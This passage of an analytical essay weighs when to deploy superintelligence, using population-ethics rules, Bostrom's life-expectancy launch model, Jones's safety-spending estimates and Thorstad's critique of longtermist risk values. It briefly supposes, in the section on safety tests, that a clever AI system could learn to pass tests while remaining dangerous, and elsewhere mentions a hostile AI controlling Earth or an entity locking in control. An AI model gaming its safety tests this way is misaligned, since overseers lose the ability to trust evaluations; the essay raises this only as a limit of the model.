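On this answer, we mainly try to do what is best for people who exist or will exist whatever we do. We have only minimal duties to possible people. We must not create miserable lives, and if we create someone, we should not leave them much worse off than we easily could have made them, or create a much worse-off person when we could just as easily have created a better-off one. Ordinary views about parenthood have this structure, and holding them doesn't require ranking all possible families. People are free to remain childless, but those who have children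 owe them care, and it would be thoughtless to have an unhealthy child now if waiting a month meant having a healthy one.

The answer makes Thornley's cases less puzzling. Creating Amy at 1 is careless if creating Bobby at 100 would have taken no more effort, but it may be acceptable if waiting for Bobby would have meant giving up something important for 15 years. The 99-point difference doesn't measure how wrong the choice is, because the duty is only to take reasonable care.

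This differs from the view that no two worlds with different people can be compared. Greaves objects to that view with a case where adding one person would turn everyone else's bliss into hell. We can condemn that addition on the basis of either minimum duties or concern for existing people, without a complete ranking of worlds.

A harder objection is that giving up rankings doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems. Greaves reports that Arrhenius has versions of them that concern what we ought to choose and don't mention which outcome is better. A defender of minimum duties therefore still has to reject one of the reformulated conditions. The duties are also vague when a government most needs guidance. Waiting five years before deploying AI is a difficult precaution to choose if up to 310 million people die in the meantime, and "reasonable care" doesn't specify how many of those deaths a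 better future would justify.

### What the rules imply about extinction risk

On all these views, the deaths of existing people can count as a reason to prevent extinction. The views differ on how much the existence of later people adds. Suppose later generations have no chance of existing unless the 8 billion people in World A each give up 10 points of welfare. The table shows how large a chance the sacrifice must create to make things better, if we multiply values by their probabilities.

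| Rule | 80 billion later people at 40 | 10,000 billion later people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Critical level of 10 | About 3.3% | Never |
| Variable-value view, with the 100 billion curve | About 4.8% | Never |
| Average view, with 100 billion past people at 10 | About 6.4% | Never |
| Average view, without past people | Never | Never |
| Counting only the first 8 billion | Never | Never |

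On the total view, the sacrifice loses 80 billion points and the later people at 40 would add 3,200 billion, so it breaks even at a 2.5% chance of success (80 ÷ 3,200). With much larger futures, the required chance becomes tiny. In his paper on fission, Thornley imagines 10 billion people per century living wonderful lives for the next billion years. On the total view, the present generation would have to reduce its own lives to barely worth living even if this raised the chance of such a future by less than one in a million. On hard person-affecting views, the sacrifice is wrong even if it is certain to work, and on soft views it is at most permissible.

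Wide views don't require preventing extinction either. They can imply that a government should prefer later people at welfare level 40 to different people at level 1, but if humanity dies out, there is nobody to pair with the people who would have lived. Wide views therefore support improving future people's lives more strongly than ensuring that future people exist.

On Pummer's view, the happiness of future people creates no moral pressure to avoid extinction, though it can permit us to make sacrifices for them. He considers a choice between saving 100 existing people and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people. Multiplying the probability by the number of people gives 100 billion expected new lives, but Pummer doesn't commit himself to this method, so his view need not permit us to abandon the 100. If the happy future were very likely, he thinks we would be permitted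 to choose it but not required to.

Thornley concludes from his dilemma that individuals and governments should probably do more to reduce the risk of extinction. If every person-affecting view is false, some other view is true, and many of the others give additional weight to happy future generations. The inference is reasonable, but the table shows that it settles little. The average view may give no reason to reduce the risk, depending on who belongs in the average, and a critical-level view gives none if later lives would fall below the critical level. Even a requirement to create happy people when all else is equal doesn't determine how many existing people we may let die to make happy future people more likely to exist.

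## Calculating for people alive today

Whichever of these rules a government adopts, it also needs to know what people alive today stand to gain or lose. Bostrom measures this in years of life, and asks when launching superintelligence would give these people more years.

### When a launch raises life expectancy

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly a life expectancy at birth of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everybody's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that risk would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

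*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m₁* the rate after a successful one, and let *q₀* and *q₁* be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)*.

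If life after success is twice as good as now, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If medicine adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33.3% at the present quality of life and 66.7% if life becomes twice as good.

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and people who copied their minds onto computers might live far longer still. Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen argue that, because such long lives may be possible, the far future may matter most even for the welfare of people alive today. A 1% chance of living for a million years adds 10,000 years to a person's life expectancy, more than everything else in the calculation combined. It is doubtful whether anyone should plan around such a chance, and Bostrom leaves it out.

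The 97% figure is so high partly because the alternative is never launching, which few people who want to slow AI down are asking for. The acceptable risk is much lower if the alternative is a delay that makes AI safer.

### How long to wait

In the timing model, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year until the launch, and safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by the same fraction every year. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person's expected remaining years are

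*E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) ÷ m₁*.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. *P(t)*, the risk at launch, starts at *p₀* and shrinks at a rate *r*, so it equals *p₀ × e^(−rt)*. The delay that gives the most expected years is

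*t\* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The table gives some of the delays Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
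| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety progress is slow, an early launch is favoured because waiting gains little. Delays are also short if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long delays are favoured only if the rate of progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

The best moment to launch can still be very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the formula gives a delay of just under nine years, when the chance of extinction would still be 32%. Further safety work would continue to lower the risk, but people alive today would then lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths during the delay than they would gain from the work.

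### The five-year case

Bostrom doesn't discuss the five-year case, so the figures below come from putting its invented numbers into his formula. Deploying now gives an existing person

*0.90 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years*.

At a death rate of 1 in 40, about 88.2% of people survive a five-year wait, and the average person lives 4.7 years during it. Waiting therefore gives

*4.7 + 0.882 × 0.94 × 1,400 ≈ 1,166 expected years*,

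so deploying now is better by 94 years. But a death rate of 1 in 40 would kill about 960 million people in five years, while the actual number is about 310 million. The actual death rate is about 0.75% a year, at which 96.3% of people survive the wait:

*4.9 + 0.963 × 0.94 × 1,400 ≈ 1,272 expected years*.

Now waiting is better, by 12 years.

The two rates differ because Bostrom chose his to make the average remaining life 40 years, and a constant rate can do that only by overstating deaths in the early years. Most people face little risk of death for decades and then a high risk in old age. The actual rate is clearly the better input for a delay of a few years, but it would be a poor choice for a delay of 40 years, because the death rate of people alive today would rise far above 0.75% a year as they aged.

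Whether waiting is better depends on the death rate used. The first year of waiting lowers the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. In that year, 2.5% of people die at the model's rate, but only 0.75% at the actual rate. Under the formula, the best choice is to launch at once if the model's rate is used, and to wait 4.7 years if the actual rate is used, which is almost exactly the delay the government is considering. The two options break even at a death rate of about 0.95%.

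Neither result is robust. A lead of 12 years in 1,272 is about 1%, so it would disappear if some other danger, such as a nuclear war, had a 1% chance of killing everyone during the wait. The five-year case assumes there is no such danger. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) made these background dangers the main reason to hurry. In that model, humanity should launch once the proportional rate at which AI becomes safer falls to the yearly risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would rationally accept more risk.

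### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

Some people value a year of life less the further away it is. Bostrom models this *pure time preference* with a discount of 3% a year, which reduces the 1,400 years after success to the equivalent of about 33. People then gain less by hurrying, while the danger of dying soon is barely discounted, so the best delays get longer.

If life after success is also much better than life now, discounting can shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with it. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the best delay with discounting drops to 6.7 years.

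The same changes can reverse the verdict in the five-year case.

| Assumptions | Deploy now | Wait, death rate 2.5% | Wait, death rate 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | 1,260 | 1,166 | 1,272 |
| Only 60 years after success | 54.0 | 54.5 | 59.2 |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 29.3 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 58.6 | 50.9 | 55.3 |

The figures are expected years of life. Those in the last two rows are discounted, and those in the last row are also adjusted for quality. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, waiting is better at either death rate, because the five safe years before deployment are a large part of what anyone has to lose. If success makes life twice as good and people discount the future, deploying now is better at either rate. The choice therefore depends on how good life will be afterwards, even for someone who is sure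 about the death rate and the risks.

Counting expected years also makes a 1,400-year life worth 35 lives of 40 years. Most people would turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for playing. Bostrom represents this aversion to risk by raising the number of (discounted, quality-adjusted) years to the power of 0.74, a typical value in health economics. Without discounting, the long life is then worth about 14 of the short ones. In the example with an initial risk of 50%, this adjustment lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years, but it doesn't change which option is better anywhere in the table above.

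Bostrom concludes, perhaps too confidently, that even substantial risk aversion does not change the overall picture. The studies behind his value for risk aversion can hardly have observed how people choose between a normal lifespan and one of 1,400 years, and someone who gains almost nothing from the second thousand years would be far more cautious.

### Pausing late and testing

Safety work probably won't progress at a constant rate. Researchers have to practise on weaker systems until one capable of superintelligence exists. They can then study that system directly, probe how it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and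 then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

The timing of the fall in risk could matter more for the five-year case than anything in the table. If the risk falls from 10% to 7% in the first year and takes four more years to reach 6%, a one-year wait gives about 1,271 expected years at the model's death rate and 1,293 at the actual rate. At either rate, this is better than both deploying now and waiting five years. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for powerful new models is much closer to this kind of pause than a ten-year stop is.

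Death rates may also change while people wait. AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or provoke a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. Medicine could improve without superintelligence. Bostrom estimates that if a treatment cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year delay would carry the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. Critics of the paper think he should have estimated how likely such a breakthrough is, instead of treating it as one scenario among several. They seem right, since slowing ageing by other means would remove much of the reason to hurry.

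Bostrom also models a decision-maker who doesn't know the risk and gives equal probability to seven initial levels between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Before the first test, the average risk over the seven possibilities is 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers this estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. A single test can't reliably distinguish a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, since they pass 90% and 80% of the time.

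A decision-maker with such tests should let the results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. A government that commits to exactly five years can't respond to the results in this way. But the tests have value only if people are willing to act on a failure. The model also assumes that the system doesn't learn to pass the tests while remaining dangerous, which a clever system might do.

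### Who gains from an early launch

An average doesn't show how much people's interests conflict. In the five-year case, waiting is better for anyone whose chance of dying of ordinary causes during the wait is less than about 4.6%. A healthy 20-year-old can expect 1,316 more years if the government waits and 1,260 if it doesn't, so waiting adds 56 years. An elderly person with a 30% chance of dying in the next five years can expect 925 more years if the government waits and 1,260 if it doesn't, a loss of 335 years from waiting.

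Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an early launch, since they have less to lose and may not be alive for a later one. A *prioritarian* view, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, therefore favours launching earlier. The younger populations of poor countries don't change this, according to Bostrom, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

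The old have few years left, but they may not be worse off, because they have already had many. To test the idea that past years count, Bostrom imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die of a genetic condition at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which would give the two equal claims.

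A different view is that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. This would justify much longer delays, because old people would have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worthless mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might cure. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but we can infer little from it about whether they would risk everyone else's lives to prolong their own.

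### Limits on what follows for policy

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and trying to delay it might do other damage. A pause that comes too early could discredit later ones. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms continued to improve during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden. A temporary halt could also become permanent, either because each year's decision-makers have their own reasons to put off the launch or because opposition to AI has hardened.

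How likely these problems are depends on who pauses. A leading company that uses its lead for extra safety work needs no new authority, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it might exempt the military or become a formality. An international ban with strict inspection could prevent both problems, but with a greater risk of becoming permanent or creating an oppressive system of control. Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate their probabilities. He also says a failed campaign for a pause might have benefits, such as more money for safety research.

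### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom, whose years of work helped make the far future a moral concern, counts only people alive today in his paper. Häggström regards Bostrom's statement that other perspectives must wait for future work as a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom present reckless conclusions and, if anyone complains, say that they only follow from one point of view.

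Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he doesn't think this point of view is correct, all things considered. It may be one part of a more complex morality, and philosophers routinely work out what a position implies without endorsing it. He has also written several papers from the impersonal perspective, including one in 2003 on how long a delay could be worthwhile. This is a reasonable defence of the research but a less convincing one of the presentation, because the paper opens by comparing superintelligence to surgery without saying that the comparison depends on whose interests count, and policymakers are more likely to remember the comparison than the caveats.

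Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom measures people's welfare and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks an average person would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also wants a solid majority of humanity to consent before anyone takes the risk. He has no survey to support his prediction of how people would answer, and some might refuse only because they don't believe in the 1,000 years. But it seems likely that many people who want to live longer would still not risk everybody's life to do so.

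Many of those preferences concern family. Bostrom thinks their effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. The effects can cancel out this way only for relatives who are already alive. A woman who hopes for grandchildren has a reason to avoid extinction, but nobody has a matching reason to hurry for the sake of relatives who don't exist yet. Bostrom accepts that people may also care whether the world goes on, but says this concern belongs in an analysis that includes future generations.

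Even a modest concern for humanity's future could change the decision. At the model's death rate, waiting five years lowers an existing person's life expectancy by 94 years, or about 7.5%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity's survival more likely would choose to wait.

Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find this monstrous. Yet it has the same value in the simple model as a 97% chance that everyone dies, and anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because the 3% who survive in the first case could have descendants.

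Bostrom answers that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and his later models add some of what it leaves out. He also thinks killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers are the same. Such killing would also create extreme inequality between those killed and those spared, whereas extinction would affect everyone alike.

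These differences are real, but they mostly support the critics' point that life expectancy is a poor guide when many people may die. The problem also arises at much lower risks. In the five-year case, deploying now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone. Measured by life expectancy, that is equivalent to killing 820 million people so that the other 7.4 billion can live for 1,400 years. Someone who would refuse to do that but would still deploy has to explain why the 10% risk is better, and can't appeal to expected years, because the total is the same in both cases.

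The model also has only two endings, death and a long good life. We can add the other outcomes listed earlier, using the probabilities from the variant of the five-year case in which waiting makes extinction less likely but a bad lock-in more likely. We assume that a catastrophe with survivors kills 25% of people, and that a life of great suffering is as bad as a long good life is good. At the actual death rate, waiting is then better only if a long life in a lock-in is worth at least 54% of a long life in freedom. Waiting is therefore better only for people who would be content under a comfortable lock-in.

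### What faster growth is worth

Economists have weighed the risk against gains in income as well as years of life. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept if AI raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, and the acceptable risk is about 33%. If people are more risk-averse, the benefit shrinks faster and the acceptable risk is 2% or less.

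The difference is so large because, beyond a certain degree of risk aversion, wealth can add only a limited amount of welfare. At one commonly used value for risk aversion, utility is a constant minus the reciprocal of consumption, so the first doubling of consumption adds as much welfare as all later increases put together. For somebody who is already comfortable, even the growth of 20 to 30% a year that Growiec and Prettner expect in a good transition would therefore justify little additional risk of death.

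If AI also lowers death rates, the acceptable risk rises again, even for people with strong risk aversion, because each additional dollar adds less welfare than the last, while an additional year of life adds a full year of welfare. This is why Bostrom's thresholds are so much higher than those for income alone. Most of the case for taking a large risk on behalf of existing people depends on AI greatly extending their lives, and it would be much weaker if AI made them ten times richer but they still died at 80.

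Growiec and Prettner evaluate scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance in a similar way. They conclude that a typical person would want to put substantial resources into lowering extinction risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody build transformative AI.

### Spending on safety

Besides waiting, society can lower the risk by spending money on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. He starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which US agencies put at about $10 million. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

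At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, this is roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. Jones compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

People should spend less than this if money can't remove the whole risk. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

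*s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V*.

Here *δ* is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend just under 2% of GDP.

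Jones's full model gives larger numbers. Its baseline has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows how the best yearly spending changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
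| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Baseline, plus concern for one future generation | 29.5% |

Only the last row counts anyone who isn't alive yet. It adds a generation as large as the present population and values each member's life at twice an average American's remaining life, because newborns have more years ahead of them.

All of the inputs are uncertain, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. Counting only existing people, the average best share was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. The average rose to 18.4% when the simulations included concern for one future generation. It was 20.7% when they counted only existing people but allowed risks of up to 10%.

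In a third of the original simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. A rough test is to multiply three numbers: the value of the removable risk in years of income, the share of it that a year's GDP would remove, and the number of years available. If the result is below 1, spending nothing is best. The baseline gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and spending nothing would be best for people alive today.

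The weak point of the argument is its estimate of how much research reduces the risk. Agencies have a good deal of evidence on what people pay for safer cars, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research lowers the chance of extinction. Jones had to guess a range for that effect, and his 8.1% is an average over the guessed values. The first billion dollars would very probably do more good than the hundredth billion, so the case for spending more than now is stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP.

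The value of a statistical life is also estimated from small risks. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk by four points in the five-year case would be worth $400,000 a person, almost five years of American GDP per head. Most people couldn't pay that, even if they wanted to. The ordinary deaths during the wait come to about $380,000 a person, which nearly cancels the benefit. The result is as close as when counting deaths, because every life is given the same value, however many years the person would have gained.

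According to Jones, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also find in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large government spending to reduce existential risk without placing any weight on future generations. A government can therefore defend the spending to voters who care only about themselves and people they know.

Calculations for people alive today support both taking large risks with AI and spending heavily to reduce them, because the life these people could have if AI goes well is so valuable. The more that life is worth, the more it makes sense to pay for a better chance of reaching it. If safety spending could lower the risk from 10% to 6% without any delay, existing people would have 1,316 expected years, more than if the government deployed AI now at 10% risk or waited five years for the same reduction.

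## Adding future generations to the calculation

In Jones's model, concern for a single future generation nearly doubles the optimal spending on safety. There could be thousands of later generations, and on the total view each person in them counts as much as anyone alive today. This thought underlies *longtermism*, which *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes as roughly the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. How strongly longtermism supports waiting in the five-year case depends on how many people would live later, how long humanity would survive other dangers, and how good those people's lives would be.

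### How many people could live later

About 100 billion people have lived so far. Estimates of how many will live in the future differ enormously, depending on assumptions about how long humanity will last, whether it will leave Earth and whether digital minds count.

| Future | Assumptions | Lives to come |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates stay low | 1.66 births per woman, no extinction | 20 to 30 billion |
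| Humanity stays on Earth | 11 billion lives a century for a million years | About 10¹⁴ |
| Humanity fills the Solar System | 2 × 10¹⁹ lives a century for 2.5 billion years | About 10²⁷ |
| Humanity fills the Milky Way | 10²⁵ lives a century for 10 trillion years | About 10³⁶ |
| The same, with digital minds | 10³⁴ lives a century for 10 trillion years | About 10⁴⁵ |

The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears made the projection in the first row. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) uses it to argue that longtermists greatly overestimate the future population. The other rows originally come from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021).

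For Earth, Newberry combines a United Nations projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 with a lifespan of a million years for our species. Mammal species typically last between 1 and 10 million years, and the age of our species suggests that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping us out in any year. Newberry doesn't shorten the million years to allow for dangers that humans create. Those dangers could at worst reduce the figure to zero, while better protection could extend it by hundreds of millions of years. But that possible gain can offset the dangers only if there is a fair chance of such protection. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it could expect about four more centuries, and the estimate would shrink from 10¹⁴ lives to about 40 billion.

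The population figures for space estimate how many people the available energy could support. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth, so Newberry multiplies Earth's 11 billion people by two billion. The calculation does not show that people would want to have that many children.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) accepts that the futures with the most people are very uncertain, but points out that they dominate the expected number of lives. Suppose we expect 10 billion people a century for a million years, but think there is a 1% chance of a trillion a century for 100 million years. That 1% chance makes the expected number about 100 times larger, whereas a 50% chance of no future would only halve it. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Newberry's estimate, which averages over several scenarios,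 is about 10³⁰. Someone who distrusts estimates that depend on very small chances of very large values will find these averages much less persuasive than the figure for Earth.

### A small cut in risk against a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than 10 trillion lives. With simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare might conclude from these figures that nothing matters more than speeding up technology.

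Bostrom concludes instead that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices can delay settlement only by years or decades. If a successful civilisation would last a billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk shortens the expected future by 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to lower the risk by one point. By this reasoning, the four-point reduction in the five-year case would justify waiting 40 million years, so a five-year wait is clearly worthwhile.

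The contrast with Bostrom's 2026 paper comes from whose welfare counts. Bostrom already noted in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance safety against speed, because people alive today will benefit only if they survive long enough.

The argument for safety also depends on the assumption that a civilisation that survives the present danger will last a very long time. If other dangers would probably end it within a few centuries, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies only a few years of delay.

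### When later risk stays constant

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, studies this assumption using a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century has the same value, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each. The chance of surviving one further century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries is the sum of these chances:

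*(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r*.

Thorstad doesn't discuss the five-year case. The figures below come from applying this formula to that case's invented numbers, with the four-point gain multiplied by the expected number of centuries after this one.

| Later risk per century | Expected further centuries | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.16 centuries |
| 1% | 99 | About 4 centuries |
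| 0.1% | 999 | About 40 centuries |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | About 400 centuries |

The five-year wait postpones the benefits of AI by 0.05 centuries. People lose less than 0.05 centuries of good life, because they still enjoy some of the wait. Waiting is therefore better in every row, but the gain is about three times the delay in the first row and about 8,000 times in the last. If we also count the rest of this century, which extinction would cut short, the gain at 20% risk rises from 0.16 to about 0.2.

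The advantage in the first row is sensitive to the assumption that nothing else threatens humanity during the five-year wait. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a 20% risk in every later century. At that rate, the chance of extinction in five years is about 1.1%, which lowers the gain from 0.16 to about 0.12.

The model also gives a century the same value whoever lives in it, so it leaves out the 310 million people who die during the wait. This is reasonable if other people are born in their place. If nobody is, we have to subtract the years they would have lived. With a 20% extinction risk per century and the low death rate that Bostrom expects after success, each would have had about 340 more years. After adjusting for the 10% chance that deployment fails, the loss is about 0.12 centuries of human life at the present population. This loss and the delay together roughly cancel the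 original gain of 0.16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, the loss from the deaths is about half a century, which is trivial next to a gain of 400 centuries.

### Why very large values need lasting safety

People who think extinction risk is very high often also think that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension. In the simple model, halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected length of the future, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing the risk altogether adds only one century. Halving a higher risk removes more of it, but the future being protected is also shorter in expectation, and the two effects cancel out.

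More generous assumptions about the future raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. Suppose the second century from now is twice as valuable as the first, the third is three times as valuable, and so on. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would then be worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction would be worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value doesn't grow, lowering the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth five ninths as much as the present century.

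The values can be very large only if the danger is brief. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a species has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. The table shows what the four points are worth if humanity faces a 20% risk per century for some time after a successful deployment, and 0.01% per century after that.

| Further centuries at 20% risk | Gain from waiting |
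|---|---|
| None | About 400 centuries |
| 5 | About 131 centuries |
| 10 | About 43 centuries |
| 20 | About 5 centuries |
| 50 | About 0.17 centuries |

If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the safe period after it adds almost nothing to the calculation, because humanity has almost no chance of reaching it. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

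Thorstad examines several reasons to expect lasting safety and finds them weak. Humanity might become wiser and more united, so that governments cared about everyone's survival and not just their own citizens', but some countries already contain more than 15% of the world's population and many contain at least 5%, so unity would raise the number of people those governments care about by at most a factor of 20. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. However, he models consumption as the source of the danger, while the greatest dangers seem to come from technology, and he assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. Space settlements would protect humanity against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile AI that already controlled the Earth.

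Advanced AI might itself provide the safety, by detecting new diseases before they spread, verifying arms treaties or stopping anyone from building a more dangerous system. The deployment risk could then be the last great danger, and reducing it by four percentage points could be worth hundreds of centuries. This is the most relevant argument for a government deciding about transformative AI. Thorstad mentions a version of it in a footnote, in which a single entity takes control of civilisation and manages its risks, but leaves it aside because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper.

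This would require the risk to fall from 20% to 0.01% per century, a factor of 2,000, and stay there for thousands of centuries. AI would also help people invent new weapons, and any system responsible for safety would have to remain reliable through many upgrades and changes of circumstance. An entity powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could probably prevent any change of government too, so the safe future might be a lock-in. If a century of life in that lock-in is worth a tenth of a century in freedom, the 400 centuries are worth only 40 centuries in freedom.

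However, even a small chance of lasting safety can matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that later risk falls to 0.01% and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Humanity can then expect about 104 further centuries, and the four points are worth about 4.2 centuries. Thorstad's argument works well against someone who is certain that risk will remain high, but much less well against someone who is unsure.

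*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises a different doubt, that avoiding extinction soon might mainly lead to slightly longer or better futures and hardly affect the chance of an enormous one. Similarly, someone who finds a pen missing from their desk should expect it to be nearby, not on Mars. In the constant-risk model, though, raising the chance of surviving deployment from 90% to 94% raises the chance of reaching each later century by the same proportion, 4.4%. The gain would be smaller for distant centuries if the futures saved by waiting were unusually fragile. For example, a society that needed five more years to avoid disaster with AI might also handle the next dangerous technology badly. This possibility is a good reason to lower the estimate, but it doesn't show that the effect on distant centuries is negligible.

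### Three mistakes in valuing lower risk

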